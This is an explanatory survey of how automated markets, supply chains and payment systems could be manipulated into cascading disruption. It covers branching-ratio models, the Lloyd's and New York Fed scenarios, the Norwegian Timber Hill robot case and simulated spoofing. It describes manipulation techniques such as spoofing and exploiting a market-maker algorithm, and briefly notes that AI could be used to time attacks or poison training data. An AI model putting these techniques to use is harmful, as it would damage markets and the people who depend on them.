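# Adversarial attacks on interconnected automated systems as a route to global disruption

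## How automated markets, supply chains and administrative systems can be attacked

Interconnected automated systems are software systems that act without a person approving each case and feed their outputs into other such systems. Exchanges, warehouses, shipping firms, banks and tax offices depend on them. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can influence it, including the orders it accepts, the data feeds it reads, the software updates it installs and the suppliers it relies on. It is not yet known whether a deliberate attack through one of these points could set off reactions large enough to disrupt several countries at once.

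### Inputs, rules and outputs

Suppose a saver taps "sell" in a phone app. The broker's software sends the order to an exchange, where a matching program pairs it with the highest standing offer to buy. That offer came from a trading firm's program, which now owns the shares and lowers the price at which it will buy more. Within milliseconds, programs at other firms read the lower price and adjust their own, and no person reviews any step after the tap.

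A supermarket's stock system works similarly but more slowly. The till scans a carton of milk and subtracts one from the recorded stock. When the record falls below, say, 200 cartons, the system automatically orders more from the dairy. The dairy's system reserves the milk and books a lorry, and the haulier's software rearranges the day's routes.

One hypothetical example of an automated administrative system is a benefits office that receives monthly wage reports from employers' payroll programs. The office's software compares each wage with an income limit and raises, cuts or stops the payment. The bank pays whatever amount the office's instruction specifies. If the recipient then misses a rent payment, the landlord's software may automatically send a demand.

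Like real systems, the ones in these simplified examples act on records without checking that they are correct. The stock system uses the recorded number of cartons and never counts those on the shelf, so if the record is wrong, it will order the wrong amount even while following its rule perfectly. A trading program reacts before anyone can notice such a mistake, whereas a clerk may have weeks to catch a wrong benefit decision.

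### Order books, margin and common dependencies

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell on an exchange, visible to other traders. The review *Limit Order Books* (2010) defines the bid as the highest price among the buy orders, the ask as the lowest price among the sell orders, and the spread as the gap between them. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in which Microsoft shares have a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, so the spread is seven-tenths of a cent. An order then arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. It takes the 1,700 shares on offer within that limit, and the remaining 300 stay in the book as the new bid at $24.08, while the ask moves up to $24.09. This one order has changed both the bid and the ask, which every other program reads. Traders may also cancel any order that has not yet traded, which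 is important for manipulation.

A market maker is a trader, usually an algorithm, that continuously quotes a buying price and a selling price and earns the difference. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Futures Glossary* describes the market maker's stock of securities as a buffer against temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers. When market makers withdraw, liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) falls, and an order that would have barely moved the price an hour earlier can move it a long way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms have improved liquidity in normal conditions, though some types may worsen periods of stress.

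High-frequency trading is the fastest part of automated trading. It has no single legal definition, but Sánchez Serrano (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Systemic Risk*, finds that most definitions share three features: automated processes, high speed, and very large numbers of orders or quotes. The European Union's MiFID II rules define the broader category, algorithmic trading. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, this definition covers trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention, but not software that only forwards orders.

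Algorithms handle much of the trading in major financial markets. *High Frequency Trading*, an April 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, put the high-frequency share at roughly 55% of US equity trading and about 40% in Europe. It also cited Commodity Futures Trading Commission figures for October 2012 to October 2014, when algorithms were on at least one side of nearly 80% of trading volume in currency futures but only 38% in farm-product futures. These figures are a decade old, but a more recent Business Standard editorial, *Trading with machine*, described algorithms as dominant in every segment of India's National Stock Exchange.

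Margin is the money or collateral that a trader deposits to cover possible losses. The CFTC describes two levels, an initial margin for opening a position and a lower maintenance margin that must always remain in the account. If the initial margin is $10,000 and the maintenance margin is $8,000, a loss of $2,500 leaves $7,500, and the broker must demand another $2,500 to restore the initial level. A trader who cannot pay may have to sell. In automatic liquidation, software sells a borrower's collateral once its recorded value falls below a set level.

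Such sales can push the price down and force other people to sell. A cascade is a chain of failures or forced reactions in which each step triggers the next. The CFTC uses the word specifically for stop-loss orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a chosen level and may then trigger other stop-loss orders set at lower prices. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast.

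Damage can also reach many organisations without passing from one to the next if they share a common dependency, meaning a supplier, program or data source that they all rely on. If the supermarket, the haulier and the benefits office in the examples above all rented computers from the same company, a failure there would stop all three at the same time, even though they have no dealings with each other.

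### Three kinds of attack

An attacker can feed a system false inputs without tampering with the system itself, so the software works as designed but acts on wrong information. The input might be a fake news report for a trading program or a forged wage record for a benefits office. Programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) can be attacked in the same way through an oracle, a service that supplies them with outside data, usually prices.

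Attackers can also trigger a system's rules with actions that look legitimate. The Congressional Research Service describes a strategy called momentum ignition, in which a trader takes a position and then rapidly submits and cancels many orders, with some real trades among them. The trader aims to make other firms' algorithms trade more aggressively, or to push the price down far enough to trigger stop-loss orders, and closes the position after a small price move.

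In spoofing, a related attack, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand. US law bans it by name in futures markets, while the SEC pursues it in securities markets under general rules against fraud and manipulation. Honest traders cancel orders too, so a cancelled order proves little by itself, and the case depends on what the trader intended. Outside finance, an attacker could conceivably reserve every lorry in a region and cancel at the last moment, or overwhelm a benefits office with valid appeals.

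Finally, an attacker can take over or disable a system, for example with a stolen password or malicious software hidden in an update. An attacker can disable a system without knowing how its rules respond to prices or stock levels, but must break in or find a way to overload it, while a spoofer needs only a trading account.

Attackers can combine these methods, for example by taking over the dairy's computer and using it to send the supermarket false delivery notices. Accidents can look much the same from outside. Sánchez Serrano cites work by Kumiega and colleagues (2016), who trace systemic risk in algorithmic trading to large traders' programs acting in step, unintended orders from out-of-control algorithms, and security breaches. Only security breaches require an attacker, so a sudden market disruption is weak evidence of an attack.

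### From theft to global disruption

Attacks vary widely in scale, so it helps to distinguish four levels of outcome. In a theft, the attacker takes money or goods and the systems keep working. A local disturbance interrupts or distorts one organisation or market, usually for a short time. Wide disruption affects many organisations for days or longer. Global disruption affects several countries and sectors and does lasting harm to the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services and the jobs that depend on it.

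The amount of money lost does not determine the level of disruption. A billion-dollar theft counts only as a theft if everyone else can still trade, ship goods and pay wages the next morning. Research on financial stability makes a similar distinction. Sánchez Serrano cites two definitions of systemic risk in financial markets. Poledna and colleagues (2015) define it as the risk that a significant part of the financial system can no longer provide credit. Pagano and colleagues (2019) define it as the risk of widespread instability in asset prices and extensive losses, possibly with the collapse of important firms. Under both definitions, investors can lose large sums without the event being systemic. Even a systemic event could be limited to one country's banks, which would not be global disruption as defined here.

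Most documented attacks are thefts or local disturbances, though this is a rough judgement, not a count. It is not enough to predict what a more capable attacker might do.

### How reactions multiply

A simple model shows why a small attack might, or might not, have a large effect. Let the initial shock be s, for instance $100 million of shares that someone suddenly sells. Other programs react by selling too, and each round of reactions is g times the size of the round before. The total is

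s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

The terms after the first add up to g times the whole series, so the total is T = s + gT, which gives T = s/(1 − g). This holds only when g is below 1. The total keeps rising if g is 1, because every round is the same size, or if g is above 1, because each round is larger than the last.

The $100 million grows to $200 million when g = 0.5 and to $1 billion when g = 0.9. The same increase in g adds more when g is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about $22 million to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds $1 billion.

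| g | Total after 10 rounds of reactions ($ million) | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 686 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,100 | 5,100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1,853 | about 128,000 | no limit |

An attacker can therefore raise s by making the attack bigger or by targeting a common dependency. The attacker can also choose a moment when g is higher because others will react strongly, which may only require waiting.

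Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure something close to g using about 24 million price changes in the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded US stock-index future, from 1998 to 2010. They used a Hawkes model, which treats each price change as either a response to outside news or a result of earlier price changes. The model's main parameter, the branching ratio n, is the average number of further changes that one change triggers directly. By the same arithmetic as above, each change caused by outside news leads to n/(1 − n) further changes on average.

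They estimated n at around 0.3 in 1998–2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 after early 2007, with a peak of 0.95 during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. Ten outside events produce about four more when n is 0.3 and 190 more when it is 0.95. The model counts price changes but ignores their size and direction, so an n of 0.95 does not mean that a 1% fall turns into a 20% fall.

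Researchers still dispute how far to trust such estimates, according to the literature review in *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026). Filimonov and Sornette thought their figures were probably too low, because they fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes and missed the influence of anything earlier. Later work found that the fit can also overstate n. As *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) explains, this happens when the flow of outside news varies but the model assumes it is constant. An estimate of exactly 1 is more a sign of a problem with the fit than of a market on the edge of instability.

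High ratios also occur outside algorithmic trading. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) uses the same kind of model and reports a ratio of about 0.99 for company failures. A recession could inflate this estimate by hurting many firms at once, even if no firm's failure caused another's, but the estimate stayed close to 0.99 in all three versions of the data.

The formula's most serious simplification is that it treats the ratio g as constant. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a system whose ratio was 0.65 except during one temporary episode, when it was 1.35. A standard fit that assumed a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, which matches neither the calm phase nor the runaway one. Activity grows exponentially during such an episode but stays finite because the episode ends. For an attacker, the episode matters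 far more than the average. The ratio is also hard to measure while an episode is under way. In one simulated run with a true ratio of 1.10, estimates from the growth rate at three times during the episode were 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32.

*Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found that nearly all activity in the market's order book was a response to earlier activity, in calm and stressed periods alike. Stress raised the measured feedback, g, by only 0.0025 on average, and in one of the four months the estimated effect was negative. At least by this measure, a market close to the critical value can apparently look much the same in calm and stressed periods.

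The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a millisecond or a month, or who is connected to whom. It leaves out buyers who step in when prices look cheap and people who switch systems off. Growth without limit is possible only in the formula, because real sellers eventually run out of things to sell. The model also assumes that effects grow in proportion to the shock, but margin rules have thresholds. In the account described earlier, a loss of $1,900 triggers nothing, while a loss of $2,000 triggers a demand for cash. If many traders sit just above the same threshold, g can be near zero for a small push and above 1 for a slightly larger one.

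## Three views on whether manipulation could cause global disruption

Researchers disagree about how high the ratio g can climb in practice and how much an attacker can influence it, and their positions fall roughly into three views. The cascade view holds that one well-placed attack could set off a global cascade. The containment view holds that such attacks stay local or brief because systems have buffers and attackers have limits. The conditional view holds that the same attack is minor in calm times and dangerous when the system is already fragile. Not every author fits a single view, and the economist Jon Danielsson has written something in support of each.

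### The cascade view

Helbing (2013) makes the broadest case in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*. He argues that when the parts of a system interact strongly, one failure changes how other parts behave, and that denser networks and smaller reserves make the whole system less stable. A cascade can grow when these interactions become stronger than the friction that would slow them, or when damaged parts harm others faster than they recover. Either condition roughly corresponds to a g above 1 in the model above. Helbing uses the term "hyper-risks" for cases where different kinds of networks, such as electricity and communications, depend on each other.

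One of Helbing's simulations has 2,500 nodes on a grid. Most are linked to four neighbours, and a few have an extra link to a distant node. In each step, an infected node has an 8% chance of infecting a neighbour and a 40% chance of recovering, as long as a shared budget can pay for the recovery. Each recovery costs 80 units, and every healthy node adds one unit to the budget per step. The healthy nodes can therefore pay for recoveries only while fewer than about 76 nodes, or 3%, are infected. Beyond that the budget shrinks, and once it runs out the infection spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that people must stop cascades at the start, when the damage may not look threatening. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not come from measurements of a real economy.

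Helbing asks, without answering, whether humans have unintentionally created a "global time bomb". Most of his paper concerns failures that need no attacker, although he lists cybercrime and cyberwar among the pressures on interconnected systems. His argument is a little awkward for anyone worried about attacks, because small accidents happen every day and should already have brought down a tightly connected world if they could easily do so. The 2010 flash crash, his example from finance, erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, but only briefly.

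Connor offers a possible answer in *Adversary Instability*, an undated slide presentation from the London School of Economics. Accidents happen at random, so one is unlikely to hit the worst spot at the worst time, but an adversary can look for that spot. Connor treats past events, including flash crashes, oil crises, the 1987 stock market crash and a drone attack on a Saudi refinery, as if an enemy had planned them as financial attacks. He then varies the targets and methods to find more damaging versions.

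Connor also thinks that existing defences guard against the wrong people. They are designed to catch thieves and mistakes, but the adversary he describes need not care about profit. Trading firms already model how their own orders move prices so that they can trade with as little effect as possible, and an enemy could use the same kind of model to move prices as much as possible. In another scenario, several banks share historical data that someone has secretly corrupted. When the corruption is discovered, no bank knows what its own positions, or those of the banks it trades with, are worth. The slides describe how such attacks could work but include no measurements. They also list reasons for calm, such as the size of the bond market and the pension funds that hold bonds for years.

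Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact*, say that artificial intelligence (AI) could make this adversary more capable. They expect most malicious use to come from employees of financial firms who stay within the law, but they also foresee use by criminals, terrorists and states. Someone might feed misleading data into the training of other firms' algorithms, or use AI to create market stress deliberately and profit from knowing that it is coming. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model and find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, namely heavy borrowing, liquidity stress and opacity. This is only partly a cascade argument, because those weaknesses must already be there.

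The best-known estimate of a global loss comes from the insurance market Lloyd's (2023), which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a "hypothetical but plausible" cyberattack on a major payments system. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* reported that the scenario begins with an unprecedented, highly sophisticated attack on several financial organisations at once. Companies well outside finance then cannot operate normally because they have lost a service they all depend on, and productivity and consumer confidence fall. Lloyd's put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reported that the modellers gave the event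 a probability of about 3.3%, or once in 30 years.

The $3.5 trillion is an average over three severities, according to Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the range as $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. An unweighted average of three losses with those extremes would be at least $6.8 trillion, so Lloyd's must have given the milder cases more weight. The most severe case can have a weight of at most about 9%. If the 3.3% covers all three severities, the $16 trillion loss has a probability of no more than about 0.3% a year. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds and estimates its cost, so it is weak evidence that anyone could carry one out.

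### The containment view

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, doubts that attackers can cause global disruption. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly infiltrates a system and turns it against its owner. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that such an attacker wants speed, intensity and control, but that gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the other two. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it produces effects. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the system and the effects produced through it.

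The trade-off arises because attackers depend on secrecy and on other people's machines. Finding a weakness and learning how the target works takes time, and attackers who hurry tend to achieve less intensity and control. Maschmeyer explained on the website Lawfare that victims who discover an intrusion can neutralise it with fairly simple steps, such as revoking passwords, repairing the flaw and removing the malicious software. In Lloyd's scenario, attackers must stay hidden in several well-defended organisations and then hit them all at once, which is close to what the trilemma implies they can rarely do.

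Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. He chose this conflict because a leading cyber power faced a much weaker opponent over many years, so the limits should have been least visible there. He still found those limits, and concluded that cyber operations brought at best limited strategic benefit.

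But strategic benefit means progress towards a state's political goals, and an operation can fail to advance those goals and still do enormous damage. An attacker who only wants disruption has less use for control and could give it up for speed and intensity. The trilemma therefore constrains strategically useful attacks more than reckless ones. It also applies better to hacking than to spoofing, which requires no break-in.

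Others question how firm the trade-off is. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A commentary in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of US military cyber operations to an organisation built around patience rather than to the technology, which would make at least some of the delay a choice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that automation would ease the trade-off between how many targets an attacker can hit and how effectively.

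A separate argument for containment is that markets have recovered quickly from past shocks. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016), in *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, cite the crash of October 1987, the 1998 crisis around the hedge fund LTCM and the 2010 flash crash, after which markets recovered soon enough to keep the harm to the real economy moderate. An early-2019 article in The Conversation adds newer cases. In December 2018, E-mini S&P 500 futures fell 2.5% in three minutes and rebounded after a circuit breaker. On 2 January 2019, the Australian dollar suddenly dropped 3.5% after a profit warning from Apple and recovered before the end of the Asian trading session. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Financial Cyber Risk Is Not Systemic Risk*, agrees that the effects seen so far have been well short of systemic.

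These recoveries are good evidence that sharp price falls often reverse by themselves or after a short pause in trading, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could watch the recovery and strike again. The article in The Conversation also warns that the flash crashes had so far come in a fairly calm, rising market. In a gloomier market, traders might keep selling when a pause ends.

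General ruin is also hard to profit from. A thief needs working banks to move and spend the money, and a trader who bets on a crash needs the other side of the bet to be able to pay. Connor raises a version of this problem when he discusses put options on airline shares bought before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Put options gain value when a share price falls, and some people alleged that the buyers had traded on advance knowledge. The slides report that the affair ended in exoneration and mention the difficulty of getting such gains out.

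Attackers who want to profit should prefer limited damage, because a smaller crash is much easier to profit from than a global one, although they could misjudge it and cause more damage than they intended. This does not apply to an enemy who wants ruin for its own sake, but even a hostile state may have simpler options. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae suggest that it could cause comparable panic by credibly threatening world trade or refusing to pay its foreign debts.

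### The conditional view

Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae argue that a cyberattack could not bring down a healthy financial system, almost regardless of its severity, but that it could cause a systemic crisis if it came when the system was already under stress. In their view, the root cause of a crisis is excessive risk-taking by financial institutions, and an attack can only be the trigger. They give the example of a country's cash machines, or even its whole payment system, failing for a few days. In ordinary times people would grumble and wait. On 1 October 2008, when savers were rushing to turn bank balances into cash and the UK and the eurozone were close to running out of it, the same failure could have destroyed confidence and turned a bad situation into a systemic crisis.

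An attacker must therefore get lucky, create the fragility, or keep hidden access for years and wait. Danielsson and colleagues count one systemic crisis per OECD country every 42 years, so an attack in a random year would have about a 2% chance of coinciding with a crisis in a given country. If crises arrived independently from year to year, an attacker who could wait ten years would have about a 21% chance of seeing one there, and a better chance with several countries to choose from. But Maschmeyer considers it difficult to stay undetected for a decade, and Danielsson and colleagues think only the largest states could manage it.

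*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates how much the timing of a cyberattack matters. It uses confidential records from Fedwire, the US system for large payments between banks. In 2020, Fedwire carried over $3 trillion a day, and the five most active banks accounted for roughly half of all payments. For each day of the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers estimated what would have happened if a cyberattack had stopped one of the top five banks from sending any payments. The bank would still have received money, so it would have accumulated cash that other banks were expecting.

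They then recalculated the reserves that every other bank would have held at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous thirty days. They fixed the size of this margin, relative to average reserves, at its level on 19 February, before the turmoil. Otherwise the large swings in March would have widened the margin and made the banks look safer than they were.

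Averaged over 2020, the attack would have impaired banks responsible for about 40% of payments, excluding the attacked bank. At the peak in early March, the figure was around 60%. In another version, banks that were missing too much incoming money stopped their own payments for the rest of the day. This raised the share of impaired banks only slightly, but the total payments that banks failed to make were nearly three times as high in March as in other months.

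The authors also modeled a five-day outage, assuming that the other banks kept paying as usual. They measured the shortfall, the money needed to bring all impaired banks back to the threshold.

| Length of outage | Average shortfall in 2020 | Shortfall in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $120 billion | $164 billion |
| Five days | $1.1 trillion | almost $1.5 trillion |

Market stress raised the shortfall by a little over a third, while four more days of outage multiplied it by about nine. This supports the conditional view, but on these figures the speed of repair matters much more than the timing of the attack. Cash from the Federal Reserve also helped. The share of the network at risk began to fall in the second week of March, when the Fed was injecting large amounts for other reasons.

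Eisenbach and colleagues assume that the attack works and do not estimate how likely it is. In their study, an impaired bank is short of reserves, which is much less severe than bankruptcy, and they note that no cyberattack has yet caused a systemic event. But the pattern extends beyond one month. Between 1997 and 2020, a ten-point rise in the VIX, an index of market volatility, was associated with about $70 billion more in payments per day and a larger share for the biggest banks.

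The authors suggest that ransomware gangs may choose volatile periods in the hope of a larger payout, and that a war can bring market turmoil and cyberattacks at the same time. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) presents an index of the US financial system's cyber vulnerability that combines cyber data with financial, economic and network data. If attackers wait for volatile periods, attacks are more likely when they would do more damage, and an estimate that treats likelihood and damage as independent will be too low.

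The conditional view comes close to the cascade view if an attacker can create the bad moment. Danielsson and Uthemann raise the possibility that AI might find the right time to strike or help create a liquidity crisis that amplifies the main attack, but they give no evidence that anyone has done this.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is about five questions. None of these authors answers all five, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

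| Question | Cascade view | Containment view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders steer automated systems? | Yes, and a skilled attacker can aim for the most damaging reaction | Only briefly, before others adapt or discover the attack | Yes, but the effect is much larger when few others are willing to trade |
| Has manipulation caused a crash? | Probably, and accidental crashes show what a planned one could do | No, at most it added to crashes with other causes | It may have tipped a market that was already under stress |
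| Does damage spread? | Yes, across firms, sectors and borders | It mostly stops at the first victims and those who deal with them directly | Little in calm times, widely when reserves are short |
| Can people stop it in time? | Often not, because reactions outrun human decisions | Usually, with trading pauses, backups and repairs | Yes, unless an earlier crisis has used up the buffers |
| Do AI agents alter the answers? | Yes, through faster reactions and a better choice of targets | Not much, since attackers still need secrecy and defenders have AI too | Mainly by improving the timing of attacks and speeding up crises |

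These questions matter more for some attacks than for others. Whether outsiders can steer trading programs is decisive for spoofing but hardly matters for an attack that shuts down a payments company. Proof that a manipulator caused a crash would not rule out containment if the crash reversed in twenty minutes.

The conditional view is the easiest to test because it predicts that similar attacks will have very different effects in calm and stressed periods. The New York Fed's figures suggest that this is right, but they also give some support to the cascade view, because even on an average day in 2020, losing one large bank would have left much of the payment network short of cash. A good test would compare real attacks of similar size from both kinds of period, but serious attacks during a financial crisis are rare, so researchers rely mostly on simulations and accidents.

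It is unclear whether AI agents would worsen a financial shock or dampen it. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a 2025 talk at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Danielsson described flash crashes as "important but not systemic" and worried more about banks whose AI predicts a crisis. Each bank would try to sell and call in loans before the others, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. If the same systems rated a shock as minor, they would buy while prices were low and absorb it. An attacker would then have to make the systems rate the shock as serious.

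## Whether outsiders can steer trading algorithms with their own orders

In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders showed that a private investor with a home computer could steer a professional trading program. They did not know each other, but each had noticed the same weakness in a robot that Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran on the Oslo stock exchange. *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the criminal case that followed, describes the events in detail.

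### The robot that moved after every trade

The robot acted as a market maker in shares that few people traded. On most days it kept a buy order and a sell order in the book from morning to evening. After each trade it moved both prices, up if someone had bought and down if someone had sold. It did so however many shares had changed hands, even when a buyer took only some of the shares on offer. Information Age reported that one of the traders, Svend Egil Larsen, told a Norwegian newspaper the system was "fairly obvious". "After acting against it a few times, you see how ..." he said.

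The trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal selling price. He then made a series of small purchases, each for fewer shares than the robot was offering. After each one, the robot withdrew the remaining shares and raised both its buying and selling prices. Once the buying price had risen far enough, the trader sold all the shares back to the robot. It lowered its prices during these sales, so the last shares fetched less than the first. Both men also used the method in reverse, starting with a large sale and buying the shares back more cheaply.

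The profit came from the robot moving its prices as much after a small trade as after a large one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot buys at NOK 99 and sells at NOK 100, up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by NOK 0.50 after every trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares for NOK 100,000. Five more purchases of 10 shares each cost NOK 5,075 in total and raise the robot's buying price to NOK 102. The trader sells 1,000 shares at that price and the remaining 50 at NOK 101.50, making NOK 2,000 before fees. If the robot had instead moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares, by NOK 0.50 per 1,000, the five small purchases would have raised them by less than NOK 0.03 in total, and the same trades would have lost about NOK 550.

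Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances of price manipulation between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and the other with 30 between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Their gross gains were NOK 243,000 and NOK 156,442 respectively, an average of roughly NOK 5,500 per instance, though some attempts lost money. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reported that police had counted more than 2,200 transactions in the three companies concerned.

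Norway's Supreme Court attributed the traders' success mainly to the robot's programming. It said the shares also had to be illiquid, so that few other buyers and sellers would disturb the price, and the traders had to finish the sequence quickly, often within a few minutes, before someone else broke the pattern. The same programming error would probably have earned them much less in a heavily traded share.

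The exchange noticed fairly early. Its surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December onwards, and in February the exchange assigned a staff member to the case. On 14 March trading in one of the shares, Odfjell B, became so heavy and volatile that the head of surveillance halted it. The last instance included in the charges came 17 days later. On the containment view, outsiders can steer a program only until others adapt. Here that took more than four months, although each episode lasted only minutes.

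### Outwitting an algorithm or manipulating a market

Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000. By then they had wide public support for their "victory" over the machines, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' appeal by three votes to two.

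All five judges agreed that the conduct fell within the wording of the law. The Norwegian statute, which implements an EU directive, covers trades and orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, accepted that most short-term traders only want to profit from price swings, but these two had made their small purchases to create the swing. The experts thought that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand what was happening. Webster answered that this took a trained eye, partly because the market could see which broker the orders came through but not that one person was behind them all.

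The artificial price did not have to last, either. Webster relied on a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that even one second was long enough. The trader in that case had held a share at €73 for one second while buying 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at €80.15, which gave the trader a gain of nearly 10% within minutes.

The majority acquitted anyway, because Norwegian criminal law allows this when a statute's wording covers more than the lawmakers intended. Webster's example was an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to hide how much they want to buy. That misleads the market about demand, but nobody would prosecute it.

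Webster found several reasons to treat the Timber Hill traders the same way. People in the market widely accepted what they had done. Their trades were real, they had told no lies, and they had removed an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices so irrationally. They were also small traders who could do the market little harm. Because they usually took fewer shares than the robot offered, other traders had no reason to think that the price was too low, and the distortion ended when the episode did. A firm that automates its trading may also sensibly accept some losses to clever counterparties because a better program would cost more, and Webster hesitated to use criminal law against investors who adapt to a program's fixed behaviour. She had some doubt about her conclusion because the traders clearly intended to move the price.

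Judge Tønder, in dissent, saw no legitimate reason for creating an artificial price solely to profit from it. He thought the traders should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator. He also rejected the comparison with beating a bad human trader, because a person would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program repeated its mistake until its owners found out, and every repetition put a wrong price into the market. Tønder added that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because price swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products. This is the judgment's only specific sign of an effect beyond Timber Hill, and the court did not quantify it.

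A month later, the prosecutor, Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, asked in his slides *Robotsaken* (2012) whether people were now free to manipulate a market whenever the other party was a robot. He pointed to the majority's doubts, the need to assess each case separately and a forthcoming EU regulation. The acquittal offers little protection to a trader who is large, conceals the scheme or moves prices for everyone.

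### Why programs respond to orders that will never trade

The Timber Hill traders had to buy shares, whereas a spoofer tries to get a similar reaction with orders that never trade. Layering, a related tactic, uses a fairly large number of orders on one side of the book to push the price, according to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020).

A typical spoofer who wants to sell at a good price places a small, genuine sell order and a large fake buy order. Other traders see strong demand and raise their bids. As soon as one of them takes the genuine order, the spoofer cancels the fake one.

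Fake orders can steer trading algorithms because order books usually contain useful information. If many people want to buy, buy orders pile up and the price often rises, so a program that ignores the book loses an advantage. But the book doesn't show why an order was placed, and a cancellation is weak evidence of deception. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on the US exchange Nasdaq, and that the median order lasts less than a second.

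In an earlier paper, Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market in which this mechanism is easy to follow. Some of its traders use a strategy called heuristic belief learning. Before bidding a price P, such a trader looks at recent orders and estimates the chance that the bid will succeed as

f(P) = (B + S) / (B + S + R)

where B is the number of filled buy orders at P or less, S is the number of sell orders at P or less, and R is the number of unfilled buy orders at P or more. The trader then chooses the price that maximises the chance of success multiplied by the gain, (v − P) × f(P), where v is what the share is worth to that trader.

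Suppose a trader values a share at 110 (these numbers are invented too). At a bid of 99, B + S is 8 and R is 2, so the chance of a fill is 80% and the expected gain is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. At 101 the chance is 90% and the expected gain is 8.1, so the trader bids 99. A spoofer then places an order for 200 shares at 100. If the formula counts all 200 as unfilled, the chance at 99 drops to 8/210, or about 4%, and the expected gain to 0.4. The figures for 101 stay the same because R counts only orders at P or more, so the trader bids 101 instead.

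In the actual model, an order counts fully as unfilled only after a waiting period. Before that, only a fraction of it counts. But even if the fake order counted for only a tenth of its size, the expected gain at 99 would be 2.9 and the trader would still move up to 101.

### What the simulated spoofer achieved

Wang and Wellman ran their market with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who arrived at random times over 10,000 steps and traded one share at a time. Some used the order book, while "zero intelligence" traders ignored it and bid according to their own estimates of the share's value. Wang and Wellman varied how much that value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it, which gave nine settings for each market size. They then looked for stable mixes of strategies, in which no trader could gain by switching to another of the eleven available.

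The spoofer arrived at step 1,000 and kept a fake order for 200 shares one price step below the best bid. It could react instantly, so nobody traded with the fake order. For each stable mix that included order-book users, the researchers compared 20,000 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the spoofer was present.

Prices rose after the spoofer's arrival in all these comparisons, and by more in the smaller market. The rise tended to grow where most traders used the order book, because each higher bid became evidence for the next trader, which is the kind of feedback that the ratio g describes. Where most traders ignored the book, they partly corrected the error and the effect faded. The effect also weakened towards the end, as traders gathered more observations of the share's true value.

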